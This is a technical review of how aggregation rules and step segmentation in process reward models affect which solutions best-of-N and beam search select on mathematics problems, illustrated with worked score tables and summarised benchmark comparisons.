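# How step score aggregation and step segmentation affect the exploitation of process reward models by search

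## Step scores, search and the two design choices

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, usually with a number between 0 and 1, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. Most PRMs are large language models further trained to output scores instead of text. Researchers use them mainly in mathematics, where another language model, the generator, writes out its reasoning step by step and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

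One main use of PRMs is search. The generator produces many whole or partial candidate solutions to the same problem, and a selection procedure keeps those with high scores. Each solution has several step scores but needs a single score to be ranked, so the designer has to pick an aggregation rule, a function that turns the step scores into a solution score. The designer also has to pick a segmentation, which determines where one step ends and the next begins. The need for a single score has turned out to be less straightforward than Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, where they call it "an important but straightforward detail".

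### One problem, four scores

A shop sells notebooks at 4 dollars each and takes 5 dollars off any order of six or more, so seven notebooks cost 23 dollars. Suppose the generator is asked for the cost of seven notebooks and writes the four lines below, and a PRM gives them these scores (the numbers are invented).

| Step | Text | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seven notebooks at 4 dollars each cost 7 × 4 = 28 dollars. | 0.95 |
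| 2 | Seven is more than six, so the discount applies. | 0.90 |
| 3 | 28 − 5 = 22. | 0.40 |
| 4 | The answer is 22 dollars. | 0.80 |

The subtraction in line 3 is wrong, and the score drops there. Line 4 only repeats the result, but the score climbs back to 0.80. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula in which the PRM takes as input the problem and every step so far. The input for line 4 therefore included the error, so the 0.80 is a mistake by this PRM. The mistake is understandable because PRMs are commonly trained only on steps up to the first wrong one, as Lightman and colleagues do, and such a model gets no direct training on how to score steps after an error.

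The PRM scores each step after its last token (a token is a word or word fragment that a language model handles as a unit). One pass over the full solution gives all four scores.

### Correctness labels and value labels

The meaning of a score of 0.80 depends on the labels the PRM was trained on. A correctness label marks whether the step itself is right. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases. A language model can also assign the labels. In the notebook problem, lines 1 and 2 would be labelled good and line 3 bad, and the labelling would stop there.

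A value label estimates how often solutions that continue from this point reach the right answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced a way to make such labels without human graders, for problems whose final answer is already known:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Let a language model, the completer, write several continuations to the end.
3. Count how many arrive at the known answer.

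The soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. If six of eight continuations from line 1 end at 23, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. Suppose that from line 3, seven of eight carry the wrong 22 to the end, while one redoes the subtraction and finishes at 23. The soft label is then 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, even though any human grader would mark the step wrong. A good step in a hard problem can also get 0, if none of the completer's continuations from it reach the correct answer. Line 4 is the end of the solution, so its value label depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and here it is 0.

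*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name PRM for models that judge whether the current step is right, regardless of what comes later. It classes a model trained on value labels as a value model, because such a model predicts future success. The wider literature uses the name PRM for both, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. A score of 0.80 can therefore mean either that the step is probably right or that four in five attempts to continue from it would succeed, even when the two models' output formats are identical. The second meaning also depends on who is attempting the continuation, since a stronger completer recovers from more bad steps and finishes more good ones.

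### Four ways to choose an answer

Majority vote needs no PRM at all. The generator samples N full solutions, and the most frequent final answer wins.

Best-of-N also starts from N full solutions. The PRM scores every step of each solution, the aggregation rule reduces each solution's step scores to one number, and best-of-N selects the solution with the highest number. It uses the step scores only once, after all the solutions are written, so the PRM doesn't influence their content.

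Like best-of-N, weighted vote uses the scores of finished solutions, but it adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. If two solutions with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 both end at 23, and one with a score of 0.9 ends at 22, weighted vote returns 23 (1.1 against 0.9), while best-of-N returns 22.

Beam search brings the PRM in while the solutions are still growing. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, run it like this, for N beams and a width of M:

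1. Sample N candidate first steps.
2. Score each with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Sample M possible next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to N, and return to point 2.

With N = 16 and M = 4, four partial solutions survive each round and each gets four continuations. The loop runs until the solutions end or reach a limit of 40 rounds, and a weighted vote then chooses among the finished ones. Step scores affect which partial solutions are kept at each round, and the search can't return to one it has dropped. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the danger that an unreliable PRM can lead the search to trust spurious candidates too much and discard correct ones that score low.

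In each round of selection, Snell and colleagues rank candidates by the score of the newest step alone, as do Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. In this common design, the aggregation rule affects only the final choice, whereas segmentation affects the search from the start because each round of selection takes place at the end of a step.

### Three aggregation rules

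Call the step scores of a solution r₁, r₂, …, r_K, where K is the number of steps. The three usual rules are:

- minimum: S = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)
- product: S = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K
- last step: S = r_K

For the notebook solution they give 0.40, 0.27 and 0.80.

The product has the clearest derivation. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, then by the chain rule the product is the probability that the solution contains no error. Lightman and colleagues define their solution score this way. The formula that Gadetsky and colleagues use for the position of the first error reduces to the same product when there is no error. The minimum rests on the looser idea that an argument is as good as its weakest step. Its practical advantage is that a long run of sound steps, each scored slightly below 1, does not produce a low solution score.

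Neither argument applies to value labels. An estimate of future success after line 2 already takes line 1 into account, so multiplying the two estimates counts any doubt about line 1 twice. Zhang and colleagues also object to the minimum, because a low estimate halfway through is only a forecast, while the final estimate is based on the whole solution. They conclude that the last score is the natural choice for a PRM trained on value labels, and the product or the minimum for one trained on correctness labels.

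Practice does not follow this advice consistently. Wang and colleagues train on value labels and take the minimum step score, while Snell and colleagues train on value labels and take the last. The question was still unsettled in 2026, when *The Weakest Link Tells It All* applied the product to some PRMs and the minimum to others within one comparison, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used the last step. Other rules include the average, which *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines alongside the minimum and the last step.

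### Where the steps come from

None of these formulas defines a step. *TrajSelector* (2025) describes a typical best-of-N system as splitting the text into steps, scoring each step, and then combining the scores. Segmentation therefore determines how many scores the aggregation rule combines and where in the text the PRM produces them.

The most common method is line-break segmentation, which cuts at each newline or blank line. It works best when the generator puts every step on its own line, so Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to do this. Zhang and colleagues cut at blank lines. Alternatives include confidence-based segmentation, which cuts where the generator gave its chosen token a low probability, and model-written boundaries, where the generator writes a marker such as a tag between steps. *TRACES* (2026) reports that the literature has no agreed definition of a reasoning step,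 and Zheng and colleagues complain that the field lacks a principled way to tell where a thought begins and ends.

The notebook solution shows why this matters for the aggregation rule. Suppose the generator had written lines 3 and 4 as one: "28 − 5 = 22, so the answer is 22 dollars." The reasoning is the same, but there is no boundary right after the subtraction, so there is no score there. Assume for simplicity that the scores at the remaining boundaries do not change. The table adds two variants, one with an extra first line stating the price (score 0.90) and one with no line breaks.

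| How the text is laid out | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Lines 3 and 4 joined | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Extra line at the start | 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| No line breaks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Joining two lines doubles the minimum and more than doubles the product, even though the solution is just as wrong. Adding a harmless line lowers the product but doesn't change the minimum. Without line breaks, the three rules give the same score because there is only one number to combine. The effect of a rule therefore depends on the segmentation, so a comparison of rules holds only for the segmentation it used.

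The last column looks immune only because of the simplifying assumption. A PRM trained on correctness labels should give the joined line a low score, since that line now contains the error. Some PRMs, including the one from Gadetsky and colleagues, also insert a special token after every step, so moving a boundary changes the model's input and may shift every later score.

### Exploitation and gain from search

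Search exploits a PRM when it selects solutions that the PRM scores too highly, so that scores rise while accuracy stalls or falls. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the chosen final answer is right. The general phenomenon is older than PRMs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named it overoptimization. Past some point, optimizing harder against an imperfect reward model hurts the true objective. Picking the highest-scoring of many samples is one way to optimize against a reward model.

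Dalal and colleagues offer a simple model of how plain selection can do this. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise of standard deviation σ. One candidate is right, the other n − 1 are wrong, and the right one is better by a gap Δ. The right candidate gets a single draw of noise, which averages zero. The wrong ones get n − 1 draws between them, and the luckiest will score above its true quality by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). That bonus grows with the pool. When it exceeds Δ, the top score tends to belong to a wrong candidate. Solving for n gives the largest pool at which search should still help:

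n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This comes to about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise, and about 91 if it is three times the noise. The model assumes only one candidate is right, which is a deliberately pessimistic choice.

It is also optimistic because it treats errors as independent across candidates. A PRM can have blind spots. Lightman and colleagues show one in a problem where Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five differently coloured balls to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The generator's solution counts five ways for the bags to end up the same, one per colour, without accounting for Bob having two balls of the colour he received. The PRM fails to catch the error. If the PRM would accept the same error from any candidate, a candidate only has to make that error to mislead search, and more search makes such a candidate easier to find. A PRM can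 therefore be good at spotting errors in a fixed test set and still guide search badly. Zheng and colleagues attribute this gap to poor calibration and to search reaching text unlike the PRM's training data.

Gain from search is the accuracy of PRM-guided selection minus the accuracy of a stated baseline at the same budget. Snell and colleagues count the budget in sampled solutions, so beam search with N beams has the same budget as best-of-N. The baseline needs to be stated because it can change the gain a great deal. For example, suppose that on 100 problems with 16 samples each, weighted vote gets 64 right, majority vote 60, and a single sample 50. The gain over majority vote is 4 points. The 14-point lead over a single sample does not count as gain, because 10 of those points come from drawing more samples and don't require a PRM. Zhang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both report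 majority vote as their baseline. Gain is also limited because a method that selects among finished samples cannot solve a problem when none of the samples is right.

Accuracy in this sense depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches 23 through two errors that cancel out counts as a success. A PRM that rightly gives this solution a low score can lose accuracy as a result.

Changing the aggregation rule or segmentation can reorder the candidates even when the generator, the PRM and the budget are held fixed. The questions are therefore which wrong solutions rank highest under each choice and how much the reported gain differs between choices.

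## How the minimum, the product and the last score rank the same solutions

Best-of-N keeps only the candidate with the highest solution score, so an aggregation rule affects the result only by how it ranks the candidates. Whether that ranking makes sense depends on what the step scores estimate.

### What the scores must mean for each rule to hold

The chain rule justifies multiplying step scores only if each score is the probability that the step is right given that all earlier steps were right. Training that stops at the first error pushes a PRM's scores towards this probability, because every step it learns from follows only right steps. After an error, the correctness of a step becomes ambiguous, as Gadetsky and colleagues note, but the wrong step's low score should already have reduced the product. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) explicitly models the probability that a step goes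 wrong given that all earlier steps were right.

A score can also refer to everything written so far. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the text up to each step instead of the step alone, so after one error every longer stretch of the same solution also counts as erroneous. A PRM trained this way estimates the probability that steps 1 to t are all correct. Its last score is therefore already an estimate for the whole solution, which the chain rule would otherwise compute by multiplying the scores of single steps. Suppose a solution has three steps and each has a 0.9 chance of being correct if the earlier ones are. Scores for single steps are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, with a product of 0.73. Scores for the text so far are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, and the last equals that product. Multiplying these scores gives 0.53, because the probability for step 1 is counted three times. Ideal scores for the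 text so far never rise from one step to the next, so the minimum equals the last score.

Value estimates predict whether the final answer will be correct, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines step quality this way. An ideal value estimate is an average over all the ways the solution might continue, so it equals the expected value of the next estimate. By the last step, no continuations remain to average over. A correct solution that follows an unusual route might receive scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.97. The last score describes this solution well, while the minimum of 0.20 reflects only how doubtful the route looked at the start, and the product is 0.03.

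Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, object to multiplying value estimates because "these estimates are dependent on each other". Multiplying them double counts because each estimate is already a probability for the whole solution. Dependence alone would not be a problem, since the chain rule allows for it. Zhang and colleagues add that relying on the last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM. Snell and colleagues similarly say that taking the last score in their own system in effect turns the PRM into an outcome reward model. The label type seems to matter in practice. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last-step rule does rather poorly with PRMs trained on human step labels and much better with those trained on Math-Shepherd's value labels.

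The minimum has a weaker basis. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adopts it on the "weakest link" principle, even though the average did slightly better in its tests. The minimum is an upper bound on the probability that the whole solution is right, because that probability can't exceed the probability that the least certain step is right. The bound is exact when all the low scores come from the same doubt. If the first line may have misread the question, and a PRM therefore gives 0.88 to each of six lines that depend on that reading, the solution has roughly a 0.88 chance of being right, but the product would be 0.46.

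The minimum and the last score are also equal whenever the lowest step score is on the final step. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened in more than 40% of responses for four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's.

### Four candidates and three winners

Suppose a generator writes four solutions to one problem and a PRM gives them the invented scores below. Only A is correct. B leaves out most of the work, C has an early error but a confident final step, and D contains an error but looks equally plausible on every line. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

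| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.92, 0.90, 0.93, 0.88, 0.91, 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.555 | 0.90 |
| B, wrong, skips the work | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.85 | **0.731** | 0.86 |
| C, wrong, early error | 0.93, 0.35, 0.80, 0.92, 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.232 | **0.97** |
| D, wrong, evenly plausible | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | **0.89** | 0.627 | 0.89 |

Each rule selects a different wrong solution, and A never wins.

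D wins under the minimum because the PRM missed its error. Taking the minimum works well for rejecting a solution with one visibly bad line, but not for catching an error that scores as well as the lines around it. Such errors are probably common. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that existing PRMs consistently judge too many steps to be correct, and links this to the balance of their training data. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. The imbalance was partly deliberate, since Lightman and colleagues mostly sent their labellers wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had scored highly. A model trained on such data is given far more correct steps than wrong ones, even within wrong solutions.

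The product ranks B above A, even though both of B's lines score lower than every line of A, because B has only two factors below 1 and A has six. Wrong solutions of this type leave out the steps that the PRM could have given low scores.

C wins under the last-step rule even though the PRM gave its flawed second line a low score of 0.35, because the rule uses only the final score. The rule can therefore favor solutions that go wrong early and finish fluently, provided the PRM's scores recover after the error.

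Using the last score also has an advantage when a solution recovers from an error. If C had corrected its second line and reached the right answer, the minimum and the product would still have put it last. *ToolComp* (2025), which trained PRMs on tasks where a language model calls search and programming tools, inspected many scored solutions and found that the minimum heavily penalizes any wrong step, even if the model later recovers and answers correctly. Early scores may also be less reliable. *ReARTeR* (2025), which works on questions that require retrieving documents, found PRM scores less accurate for early steps than for those near the end. Where that holds, discarding the early scores loses less useful information.

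D beats A under the minimum by 0.01, so a score of 0.90 instead of 0.88 on A's fourth line would reverse their order. The product ranking is less sensitive, since even a score of 1.00 on that line would raise A's product only to 0.63, still well below B's. A's six scores would have to average about 0.95 to match B's product. C's win under the last-step rule depends less on the exact value of its last score than on the kind of PRM. If the scores consistently followed the definition in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, C's score could not rise back above 0.35, and A would win.

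A's loss under all three rules also results from how the example was constructed. A plain average of the step scores would put A first, at 0.907. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) measured how closely each solution score tracks correctness in real pools. The minimum tracked it best overall, followed by the last score, but the best rule varied by dataset.

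In general, a wrong solution beats a right one under the minimum if its lowest-scoring line outscores the right solution's lowest-scoring line. Under the last-step rule, it needs only a high score on its final line. Under the product, every line scored below 1 lowers the result, so a wrong solution can make up for mediocre lines by having few of them. None of the three rules helps if the PRM gives every line of a wrong solution a high score. For example, if D scored 0.94 on each of its four lines, it would beat A under all three.

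### How extra steps lower a score

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of penalties, with each step adding −ln r, where r is the step's score. A score of 0.90 adds 0.105 and a score of 0.99 adds 0.010. The total penalty is 0.589 for A's six lines and 0.313 for B's two lines. B has the higher average penalty per line, at 0.157 compared with 0.098 for A.

Step scores are at most 1, so each additional step lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that using the product creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps", and in their tests the choice between product and minimum changed accuracy by less than a point. The size of the bias depends on how close to 1 the PRM scores sound steps. Ten extra steps at 0.99 multiply the solution score by 0.90, whereas ten at 0.90 multiply it by 0.35. Lightman and colleagues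 also report that their large PRM leans slightly towards positive labels, so each sound step would lower the product only slightly.

A longer argument has more places to go wrong, so the product of its step scores should fall with length if one in ten steps scored 0.90 really is wrong. The fall is a distortion when the PRM habitually scores plainly correct steps below 1, because each line of arithmetic a solution spells out then lowers its score relative to a solution that jumps to the result.

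The minimum avoids this steady accumulation, but it isn't independent of length. Each added score is one more chance of an unusually low one. Suppose every step deserves 0.90 and the PRM adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average the three rules then give:

| Number of steps | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
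| 6 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Between 2 and 20 steps, the minimum drops by 0.04 and the product loses most of its value. The minimum's drop is still four times the margin by which D beat A. It grows in proportion to the noise, so the minimum suits accurate scores better than rough ones. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found a similar pattern. Taking the worst step clearly beat averaging for validity scores, but averaging did slightly better for redundancy scores, which the paper tentatively attributes to the redundancy scores being less accurate.

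Real errors are also less evenly spread than in this calculation. *LUCID* (2026) compared step judgements by the language model GPT-5-mini with the true rate of correct steps and found that the model severely under-rated later steps. For steps in the last fifth of a solution that merely restate something, its rate of positive judgements was 43.9 percentage points too low. Such a judge gives a long solution more low scores than chance would produce, which further lowers its minimum and product. The last score is also too low, but every candidate has one last step, so much of the error is common to all of them and does not change their order.

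Evidence conflicts on how the length of an individual step affects its score. In *LUCID*, GPT-5-mini under-rated steps of more than 200 characters by about 30 points and shorter ones by 7 to 10. *CoLD* (2025) reports the opposite tendency in PRMs, which gave higher scores to wordier versions of steps with the same content. The direction of the length bias evidently depends on the scorer, whereas each added step lowers the product under any scorer whose scores stay below 1. These effects assume a fixed segmentation, since cutting the same text into more pieces changes both step length and step count.

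Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested how often the product's preference for short solutions changes a selection. The experiment used seven models that score steps and pools of 32 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder competition problems). Zheng deleted one necessary step from one solution in each pool, kept the final answer, and rescored the shortened solution. Zheng then replaced another candidate in the pool with it and measured how often the selected solution changed.

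Averaged over all 14 pairings of scorer and problem set, the change rate under the product was 10.1 percentage points higher than under the minimum and 12.7 points higher than under the last-step rule. The product's rate was higher because deleting a step always raises the product if the remaining scores stay the same, whereas it raises the minimum only if the deleted step had the lowest score. In some cases the inserted copy had displaced the previous winner, which forces a change under any rule. Without those cases, the gaps were 9.0 and 12.3 points, and every remaining change was a switch to the shortened solution.

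The effect varied widely between scorers, with an excess of 0.7 to 26.7 points over the geometric mean, which is the K-th root of the product and so corrects for the number of steps. The smallest excess was for the Qwen team's PRM, where the difference was not statistically significant on either problem set. The experiment shows a preference for solutions with gaps in the argument, the same preference that lets B win. It does not show lost accuracy, because deleting the step left the answer intact and Zheng's summaries record no case in which a wrong answer replaced a right one.

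In Zheng's unedited pools, scored with the Qwen PRM, the product and the geometric mean often selected different solutions that both had the right answer. The two rules selected different solutions for 121 of 500 GSM8K problems, and both solutions had the right answer in 107 of those cases. On MATH-500, they selected different solutions for 216 of 500 problems, and both had the right answer in 149.

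### Whether errors compound with length

The bias against many steps concerns the level of the score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, make a further claim, that the error in the score also grows with the number of steps. They write the true probability of success as a product of conditional step probabilities, and the PRM's solution score as the product of its estimates of them. The error in the logarithm of the solution score is then the sum of the logarithmic errors at the K steps. Their proof needs four assumptions:

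1. A correct final step implies that all earlier steps are correct.
2. The random part of the step errors has an average variance of at least σ².
3. Random errors at steps more than k apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance between closer ones is never below −ρ.
4. σ² is greater than 2kρ, so that errors at neighbouring steps can't cancel out completely.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. The variances contribute at least σ²K. At most kK pairs of steps lie close enough together to be correlated, and each of them takes away at most 2ρ. Any systematic error can only add to the total, so

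expected squared log error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × K

With σ = 0.1 and no correlation, the typical error in the logarithm is at least 0.1 × √K, which is 0.2 for a 4-step solution and 0.5 for a 25-step one. An error of 0.5 makes the score too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6.

Lee and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of outcome reward models stays below a constant, whatever the length. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the variance of the outcome model's error has a ceiling independent of length. That assumption may be false, since judging 100 steps at once is presumably harder than judging 4. The proof therefore shows the effect of adding up step errors, but the advantage of outcome models over PRMs depends on the assumption.

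The first assumption fails whenever a solution makes an error and recovers. Lee and colleagues found a wrong step followed by a right final answer in 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the errors in mathematical solutions. The product of the step probabilities is then not the probability of success. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* accounts for this by treating a correct outcome as the result of either sound reasoning throughout or an error that was later corrected. The PRMs that Lee and colleagues trained did particularly badly on these solutions, and they got worse as they grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while the outcome models improved.

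The theorem also doesn't show, on its own, that a growing error harms search. Best-of-N compares solutions to the same problem, so an error that lowers all their scores equally doesn't change which one wins. A growing error leads to a worse choice only when it differs between candidates by more than their true scores do, and the theorem doesn't quantify that difference.

Lee and colleagues ran the empirical test on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question and 14 domains, from law and history to chemistry and engineering. They reused the setup of Zeng and colleagues, with 5,750 training questions and 2,063 test questions, in which solutions are split into steps at blank lines and a large language model labels the steps. They compared four kinds of reward model, two outcome models and two PRMs. In each pair, one model outputs scores directly and the other first writes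 out a verification.

In mathematics, the PRM that scores directly beat its outcome counterpart, as in earlier work. Across the 14 domains, the two performed equally well. When choosing among 16 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both reached 64.9%, compared with 57.5% for majority vote. The outcome model that writes a verification reached 70.0%, and the PRM that writes one reached 64.3%.

Lee and colleagues sorted the solutions into eight groups by step count, from 1–2 steps up to 14–162, and checked how well each model told right answers from wrong ones. Both PRMs deteriorated considerably more than the outcome models as the number of steps rose. They also measured the correlation across domains between the average number of steps and each model's improvement over majority vote. It was −0.608 for the PRM that writes verifications, −0.058 for the PRM that scores directly, and 0.399 and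 0.316 for the two outcome models.

The first measurement is stronger evidence because all four models are tested on the same solutions within each group. In the second, a correlation across 14 domains must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.608 does. That correlation is for a PRM that writes a verdict on each step and takes its solution score from a final yes or no, so none of the three aggregation rules applies to it. Lee and colleagues also offer another explanation for this PRM's weakness, which is that the filter they applied to its training data removed many long solutions. For the PRM that does use an aggregation rule, the correlation is practically zero.

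The theorem is also about multiplied scores, whereas the experiments with that PRM take the minimum, for which errors do not add up. The minimum tends to fall as solutions get longer, as in the table above, and one badly misjudged step is enough to give a correct solution a low score. The chance of such a misjudgement rises with the number of steps, which is how Lee and colleagues explain the effect informally, but their lower bound doesn't describe it.

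The effect of the last-step rule also depends on what the score means. If the score estimates the success of the whole solution, as a value estimate does, there is only one error, so errors don't accumulate across steps. The last score is then like an outcome model's score, and it is likewise an open question whether a single judgement gets harder as the text gets longer. If the score estimates only whether the last step is right given the earlier ones, the rule leaves out K − 1 factors. This avoids the accumulated noise but overstates the solution's chance of being right by an amount that grows with every step left out. When each step has a 0.9 chance of being right given the earlier ones, the last score of a 20-step solution is 0.90, but the solution's probability of being free of errors is 0.12.

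Lee and colleagues tried the last-step rule on the 14 domains. With 16 candidates, it scored 0.6 to 1.7 points below the minimum rule for all five generators. If the accumulation of step errors were the PRM's main handicap, the last-step rule should have done better, because it avoids that accumulation. However, their PRM was trained on correctness labels, and the last score is the least suitable of the three for such labels. A PRM trained on value labels would be a fairer test, but the study does not include one.

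## How the aggregation rule changes the reported gain from best-of-N

Several studies have compared the aggregation rules on PRMs trained on value labels as well as correctness labels, mostly using best-of-N on mathematics problems. The rules' results typically differ by about one percentage point. This difference was tiny compared with the PRM's gain over majority vote in the earliest comparison, but about as large as that gain in a large comparison from 2025.

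### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

Lightman and colleagues took 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and selected the highest-scoring solution to each problem under four scoring schemes. Each scheme used either the product or the minimum of the step scores, and one of two ways of treating steps labelled neutral.

| Neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as right | 78.2% | 77.6% |
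| Counted as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The results differ by at most 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, and which rule does better depends on whether neutral steps are counted as correct or wrong. Counting them as wrong lowers the score of every ambiguous line. The product includes all of these reductions, while the minimum uses only the lowest step score, which may be why the product did worse under this choice. Neither the rule nor the treatment of neutral steps changed the gain much. On questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, the same PRM reached 72.9% with the product and 100 samples, compared with 61.3% for majority vote.

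Snell and colleagues (2024) got a different ranking. They trained their PRM on soft value labels and found that using the last step's score worked better than using the minimum or the product. They write that earlier work had found the minimum best, and they attribute the difference to their labels. That description doesn't quite fit Lightman and colleagues, whose best result used the product. Snell and colleagues also found that their PRM beat an outcome reward model under the last-step rule, by a margin that grew with the number of samples. Since that rule ignores intermediate scores, the advantage presumably came from training on step labels rather than from checking steps during selection.

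Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, developed value labels independently of *Math-Shepherd* and tested ten aggregation rules. They used versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model, as generators and PRMs, on problems from grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and Python programming. The minimum and the product did worse than an outcome reward model. The maximum did much better, as did the sum of the log-odds ln(r / (1 − r)) and the average of the odds r / (1 − r), which also give extra weight to high scores.

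The success of the maximum is surprising, because a wrong solution can easily contain one obviously right line. But this PRM's early scores were usually too low to be the maximum, so the rule mostly selected a late score, and late scores were more useful. In programming, summing the log-odds over all steps gave 54.2% accuracy, below the outcome model's 56.8%. Summing over only the last three steps gave 57.8%.

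Wang and colleagues attribute the minimum's failure to soft labels, which are too low when an imperfect completer fails to finish from a sound step. The minimum is sensitive to these low scores. Hard labels err by being too high, which hurts the maximum. A test on GSM8K with three base models supports this explanation. The maximum beat the minimum by 2.3 to 3.5 points with soft labels but lost to it by 1.1 to 2.2 points with hard labels. Two PRMs trained on value labels can therefore need different aggregation rules.

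The best rule may also depend on the selection method. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* compared seven rules and chose the minimum for best-of-N and the product for weighted vote. A likely reason is that best-of-N uses only the order of the solution scores, whereas a weighted vote also depends on their size. Suppose two right solutions each have six steps scored 0.95, and three wrong solutions share an answer and each have six steps scored 0.80. Best-of-N picks a right solution under either rule. In a weighted vote, the wrong answer wins under the minimum, with a total score of 2.40 against 1.90, but the right answer wins under the product, with 1.47 against 0.79.

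In the same tests, the last score worked much better once the training data included labels for the final answer as well as human step labels. This fits the idea that the last score is useful when the PRM has learned to score the whole solution at the last step.

### Eleven PRMs under three rules

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 PRMs in 2025 with all three usual rules. Two Qwen2.5-Math generators, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, each produced eight solutions per problem for seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with each PRM's best rule in bold. Majority vote scored 66.2% with the 7B generator and 70.2% with the 72B.

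| PRM | Training labels | Last, 7B | Product, 7B | Minimum, 7B | Last, 72B | Product, 72B | Minimum, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | value | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** | 68.0 | **68.1** | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | value | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 | 66.6 | **69.4** | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | value | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 | 67.5 | **69.3** | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | value | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
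| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | not stated | **65.0** | 64.2 | 64.5 | 67.7 | **68.8** | 68.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | not stated | **65.6** | 64.8 | 64.6 | 67.7 | **69.2** | 68.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | final answer | 58.8 | 61.6 | **62.5** | 67.9 | 67.7 | **69.5** |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | final answer | 58.9 | 62.0 | **63.0** | 68.0 | 67.7 | **69.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |
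| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | value, confirmed by a judging model | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 | 69.5 | **69.9** | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | value, confirmed by a judging model | 68.5 | **69.3** | 69.2 | **70.7** | **70.7** | 70.6 |

With the 7B generator, whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B improves on majority vote depends on the aggregation rule. Its accuracy is 1.4 points above majority vote using the product of the step scores and 0.9 points above using the minimum, but 0.1 points below using only the last step's score.

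Most of the other PRMs score below majority vote under every rule. Only 5 of the 33 combinations of PRM and rule beat majority vote with the 7B generator, and only 3 do with the 72B generator. The median difference between a PRM's best and worst rule is about one point for both generators, but the difference reaches 4.1 points for EurusPRM-Stage2.

The best rule for a PRM also depends on which generator wrote the solutions. Five of the 11 PRMs have a different best rule for each generator. For example, using the last score gives both Skywork PRMs their best results on the 7B generator's solutions and their worst on the 72B generator's.

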